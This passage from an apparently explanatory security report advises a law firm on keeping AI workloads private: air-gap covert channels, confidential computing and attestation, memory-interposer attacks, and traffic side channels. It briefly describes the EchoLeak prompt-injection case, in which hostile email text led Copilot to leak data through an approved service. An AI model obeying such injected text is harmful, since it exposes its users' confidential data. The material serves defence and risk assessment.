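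These speeds come from experiments, and a real attack would probably be slower because the attacker has to correct errors. The attacker must also get malware onto the isolated machine and keep a receiver nearby. The heat method worked only between computers about 40 centimetres apart. The fan noise could reach a phone up to eight metres away, and the light method needs a clear view and a suitable sensor. ESET found no actual or suspected use of such signals in the malware it examined. A firm should control its USB drives before it tries to block these signals.

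The risk from a slow leak depends on the size of the secret. A company guarding the weights of a large model has little to fear from fan noise, because the model will be obsolete long before the transfer ends. But the highest rent a client will pay is perhaps seven characters, or 56 bits, which fan noise could carry in under four minutes and heat in seven hours.

A law firm that keeps such secrets on an isolated machine can, at very little cost, ban phones from the room and keep other computers well away from the machine. Shielding the room against radio waves costs much more and makes sense mainly for governments, whose opponents have the skill and patience to get malware inside in the first place.

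### Which controls would have stopped each case

Of the four controls below, only least privilege would have reduced the damage in every case. A private network would clearly have helped only McKinsey. These are judgements about what would have happened, and those about Binance are the least certain because the AI tool's exact role is unclear. "Ordinary software testing" here means checking logins, permissions and filters, without special tests of the model.

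| Case | Private network | Air gap | Least privilege | Ordinary software testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli | Yes, against an outsider. An employee or a thief with a hijacked laptop could still have used the flaw. | Yes, against an outsider. McKinsey would have had to replace the outside AI services that Lilli used. | Largely. A database account that could only record searches could not have read chats or changed system prompts. | Yes, if it included calling every endpoint without a login. The tests McKinsey ran missed the flaw. |
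| EchoLeak | No. The attack arrived by email and left through an approved Microsoft service. | Yes, for the automatic leak. Copilot could not have read live email, and a person could still have carried out a manipulated answer. | Partly. Access to only the files each question needed would have left less to steal. | Partly. It could have found the faults in the link filter and the approved list, but the model would still have followed hostile text. |
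| Binance | No. The attackers worked from employees' computers. | Not for the AI tool alone. Isolating the signing service would have blocked this route, but Binance needs some wallets online to pay customers. | Probably. A narrower deployment permission and a second person's approval would have blocked the route to the wallets. | Unlikely. The attackers used valid credentials. An exercise that began with a hijacked laptop might have exposed the route. |

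## Can protected hardware make a shared cloud service private enough?

The controls that would have limited the damage at McKinsey or Binance do not restrain a cloud company, whose administrators run the machines that customers rent. If the law firm rents a server for its takeover work, those administrators could read a memo while the model is shortening it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing data inside protected hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. It is an improvement on the operator's promise not to look, and it now slows processing only slightly. But researchers have broken it several times since 2025, usually by acting as a dishonest operator would.

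### Why data is readable while a server uses it

Firms usually encrypt data when storing it on disk or sending it over a network, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the data to process it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the request, the answer, and the model's intermediate results and weights as readable in the server's memory at that point. Anyone can copy them if they control the server's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines for different customers.

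With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory using keys that the hypervisor never receives. Intel calls its current version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has extended the protection to GPUs.

### Following one memo

Suppose the firm runs an open-weight model in a confidential virtual machine on a rented server, and a partner asks the model to shorten a takeover memo.

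1. **Start-up.** The hypervisor starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory and calculates a hash of the software as it loads, known as the measurement. The GPU starts in its own protected mode.
2. **Key exchange.** The firm's application connects, and the two sides use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key without sending it. Websites do the same, but here the connection must end inside the confidential virtual machine, not at some other server belonging to the cloud company.
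3. **Attestation.** Before sending the memo, the application asks for a signed proof of which software is running. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the GPU supplies its own report. If the measurement differs from the hash of the software the firm approved, the application disconnects.
4. **Processing.** The application encrypts the memo and sends it. The cloud company's network and hypervisor handle only scrambled text. The virtual machine decrypts the memo in protected memory and passes it to the GPU over an encrypted link.
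5. **Reply.** The virtual machine encrypts the shorter memo with the agreed key and sends it back. It then discards both versions, provided that its software does so.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is a good reason to ask when a provider will move its key exchange and signatures to the newer post-quantum standards. However, the statement names no algorithms and does not show that anyone can read this memo today.

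The firm still has to trust several parties. The chip manufacturers designed the protection and control the keys behind the signatures. The developers of the software inside the virtual machine matter just as much, because that software reads the memo in plain text. Attestation identifies the software but does not stop it from keeping a copy. The firm also depends on whoever guards the building, because the hardware is vulnerable to the physical attacks described below. Protected hardware does not protect against prompt injection, since the model processes a hostile email the same way wherever it runs.

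One weakness of attestation is that it identifies the software but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker can let a customer check a legitimate server, then silently divert the connection so that the customer encrypts the data for a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented this.

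### Apple's design and its successors

Apple introduced the first large consumer service of this kind in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. The system originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple data centres.

Apple set five requirements for Private Cloud Compute. The servers must keep nothing after they answer a request, and technical limits must enforce the privacy promises. No member of staff may have special access to a running server, even to fix a fault. An attacker must be unable to single out one person's data. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) notes that this is partly why the service authorises requests anonymously. Finally, outsiders must be able to check all this. Apple offers researchers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws, according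 to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*.

In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company does not rely on confidential computing alone there. For any component that could leak users' data if an attacker took it over, Apple requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough. It also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered one. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so early users did not get all of them at first.

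Other companies have followed. Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests in WhatsApp, though SC Media lists it among the systems affected by the diversion attack. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *TDXRay* (2026), a study of what Intel's protection leaks, was disclosed to six companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI: Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Their ordinary services may not use it, so a firm that buys a business chatbot account should assume the account lacks this protection unless the contract states otherwise.

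### What a public log adds

A measurement is only useful if the customer knows which software it belongs to. A customer that builds the software itself can calculate the right hash, but if it used somebody else's service, it would have to trust the provider that a particular hash belongs to a harmless program.

A public log helps with this. The provider lists the hash of every version it releases and publishes the software for inspection. The log is append-only, and anyone can check that nobody has removed or altered an earlier entry. Apple's devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running a listed version. Willison (2024) considered this the most impressive part of the design because it lets outside experts confirm that the data centre is running the software they examined.

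The log also makes secret changes harder. If a court ordered a provider to start recording one customer's requests, the provider would need to run different software, which would have a different hash. The customer's device would not connect unless the provider listed the new version in the log, where researchers could find it. But a listed version may still be unsafe. Someone has to study it, and a subtle flaw may go unnoticed for years. The log's protection also depends on reliable attestation, since an attacker who can forge an attestation report can copy a hash from the log.

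### How much speed it costs

Protection slows a model mainly because the hardware must encrypt traffic between chips. The calculations run at almost full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured this slowdown on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, and Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested the older H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

| Hardware and work | Effect of protection |
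|---|---|
| One H100 running Mistral-7B | First word arrives 21.8% later; total output falls 15% |
| One H100 running Qwen3-30B-A3B | First word arrives 27.8% later; total output falls 17.5% |
| One B200 with well-configured software | Output falls by less than 1% |
| Four or eight B200s running a model with 229 billion weights | Output falls by about 1.5% to 3% |
| B200s with standard software settings | Output falls by 30% to 40% in the worst cases |
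| Eight B200s training a model | Speed falls by 10% to 13% |

Wang and colleagues report larger drops in throughput, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed. The table uses the ordinary percentage drop, which divides by the faster speed.

Software settings explain much of the gap between good and bad results on the B200. The processor has to send the GPU many small instructions for every token, and each one takes about 12 millionths of a second longer with protection on. In a test by Asad and Grunseid with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long when the instructions were sent separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they were packaged into one. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, so a buyer should test its own model before counting on 1%. They measured only speed and assumed the security worked.

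The law firm would hardly notice even the H100 slowdowns. If a lawyer normally waits two seconds for the first word, a 27.8% longer wait adds about half a second. The firm's work would use only 6% of the server in the earlier cost example, and losing 17.5% of the server's capacity would raise that to about 7%. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15–25% spare capacity, which matters much more to a provider whose machines are always busy.

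### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the server. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, said the device for that attack cost less than 50 euros. Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two attacks.

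TEE.fail, published that October, was more serious because it worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas an earlier estimate for this kind of attack was $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives 15 minutes.

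The attack exploits a shortcut in how server chips encrypt large memories. Writing the same value to the same place twice produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker can recognise repeats without being able to read the data. Chuang and colleagues recorded how a table of known values looked when encrypted, then watched which entries an Intel processor fetched while it used a secret signing key. This let them work out the key piece by piece.

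That key let them sign a false attestation report for any computer. They also borrowed a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another machine and passed NVIDIA's check while running the work with no protection. A customer who trusted the report would have sent confidential text to the attacker.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a repair. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in its existing processors.

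The manufacturers broke no written promise, because they had excluded physical attacks from the start. But customers buy confidential computing so they don't have to trust the cloud company, and Chuang and colleagues now advise them to "ensure they trust their cloud". Confidential computing still leaves customers better off than before. An administrator in another country can no longer read the memo with a few commands, and a stranger can't walk into a large cloud company's data centre and tamper with a server. A dishonest insider now needs both control of the software and a few minutes alone with the right server.

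### New attacks and repairs in 2026

The attacks of 2026 were worse. One made physical tampering cheaper and more powerful, and several others required no physical access to the server.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked, April | Control of the server's software | Read and changed protected memory on AMD servers; forged attestation |
| DDRop, September | One brief visit; $159 of parts; control of the server's software | Read protected memory on Intel servers; forged attestation |
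| Mior, November | Control of the hypervisor and the start-up software; a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed protected memory on an AMD server; forged attestation |
| Skyfall, November | Control of the hypervisor | Recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine on AMD hardware |

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on these processors, which can check that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. An interposer makes the memory module discard a new value, so the processor reads the old one as if it were current. An attacker can use this to switch a customer's machine into a debugging mode and copy its memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5. *DDRop* suggests three groups who could get the necessary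 access: data-centre staff, people who handle the hardware before delivery, and governments that compel a company to cooperate.

The Mior attack interferes with an AMD server as it starts. A security processor normally fills in a table recording who owns each part of the memory. The researchers diverted some of those entries to a graphics card they controlled, so part of the real table stayed blank and the hypervisor could rewrite the protections. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one processor. The attack requires a graphics card, which is not much of an obstacle because AI servers contain many of them.

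Manufacturers can repair flaws like Mior, but not the weakness behind TEE.fail. AMD lists firmware for Mior and low-level processor code for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers further updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some machines are probably still exposed. Fabricked also has a fix. SecurityWeek reports that server patches for StackWarp, an AMD flaw disclosed in January, had been available since July 2025.

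A firm that rents a server cannot install these updates itself, so it should ask the cloud company for the installation dates and set its own application to reject attestation reports from machines with older firmware. There appear to be no public reports of these attacks being used against a real cloud customer, but a careful insider would leave few signs. *TDXRay* describes ways for an operator to watch an Intel processor's activity from the host software, a kind of leak that most services exclude from their threat models.

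### What encrypted traffic reveals

Protected hardware also cannot hide the size and timing of the traffic that leaves it. Most chat services stream their answers a token or a few tokens at a time so that users can start reading at once. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted piece is larger than its text by a constant amount. Someone watching the network can therefore track the length of each piece of text and the pauses between pieces, and answers on the same subject tend to produce similar patterns.

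In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the encrypted traffic from 28 models reveals about the topic of a user's question. They asked each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software on the traffic, then tested whether it could recognise the topic from wordings that were not in its training data. On a measure where guessing would score about 50%, the best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the models. Amazon's and Google's models were more resistant, at 71% to 84%.

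Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) considers the harder task of finding the one conversation in 10,000 that is about the target topic. It projects that, on 17 models, the software could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is uncertain because the test included only 11,716 unrelated questions. Even if the software raised no false alarms on any of them, the true rate could be about one in 4,000. At that rate, it would raise two or three false alarms in every 10,000 conversations, where there is only one real target.

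An opponent in a takeover has an easier job than a government searching a whole city's traffic. The opponent already knows which lawyer to watch, perhaps on a hotel's wireless network, and can combine evidence from many requests.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random amounts of text to each piece of a streamed answer to disguise the piece's length. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also deployed protection. In tests of Microsoft's version, the attack's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%, which is still high. Microsoft considers the attack impractical after the change, which may be right when targets are rare. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested.

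The law firm has a simpler remedy, because a lawyer does not need to watch a letter appear word by word. Its application can wait for the finished draft and send it in one piece, padded to a standard size.

Sharing a server can also reveal text through response times. Some services save time by reusing calculations when a new request begins with the same words as an earlier one. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which one customer inferred what others had typed by noticing which guesses got faster answers. A firm with its own virtual machine can avoid sharing these saved calculations with other customers, but a firm that uses a ready-made service should ask whether the provider keeps them separate for each customer.

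### Protected rental or the firm's own server

The law firm had planned to keep its takeover work on its own server. It could instead rent a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, which Google Cloud already offers, and run the same open-weight model there. The drafts would be just as good, and the firm would still choose the model version and write the software that reads the memo.

If the firm rented, it would not have to buy chips, and it could pay for the machine only during office hours, when it needs it. It would still need the engineer, who accounts for most of the cost of self-hosting. The cloud company could also suspend the service, so the firm would need a fallback.

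The protected cloud service and the firm's own server are closer on privacy than they look. A cloud administrator would have to exploit an unpatched flaw or tamper with a server to read the memo. An intruder who reaches an ordinary server at the firm could read it without an interposer, because the server's memory is not encrypted. A law firm's server room is also probably easier to enter than a Google data centre. In either case, the firm's own administrators could read the memo if they can change the software.

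For most takeovers, a protected machine at a large, established cloud company is private enough, and probably safer than a server that one engineer maintains part-time. A small hosting company is a worse choice because the protection depends heavily on who has physical access to the hardware. The firm should use its own server if a client's contract forbids outside providers, or if the likely opponent is a government that could order the cloud company to help. The government would then at least have to send its order to the firm, whose lawyers could challenge it.
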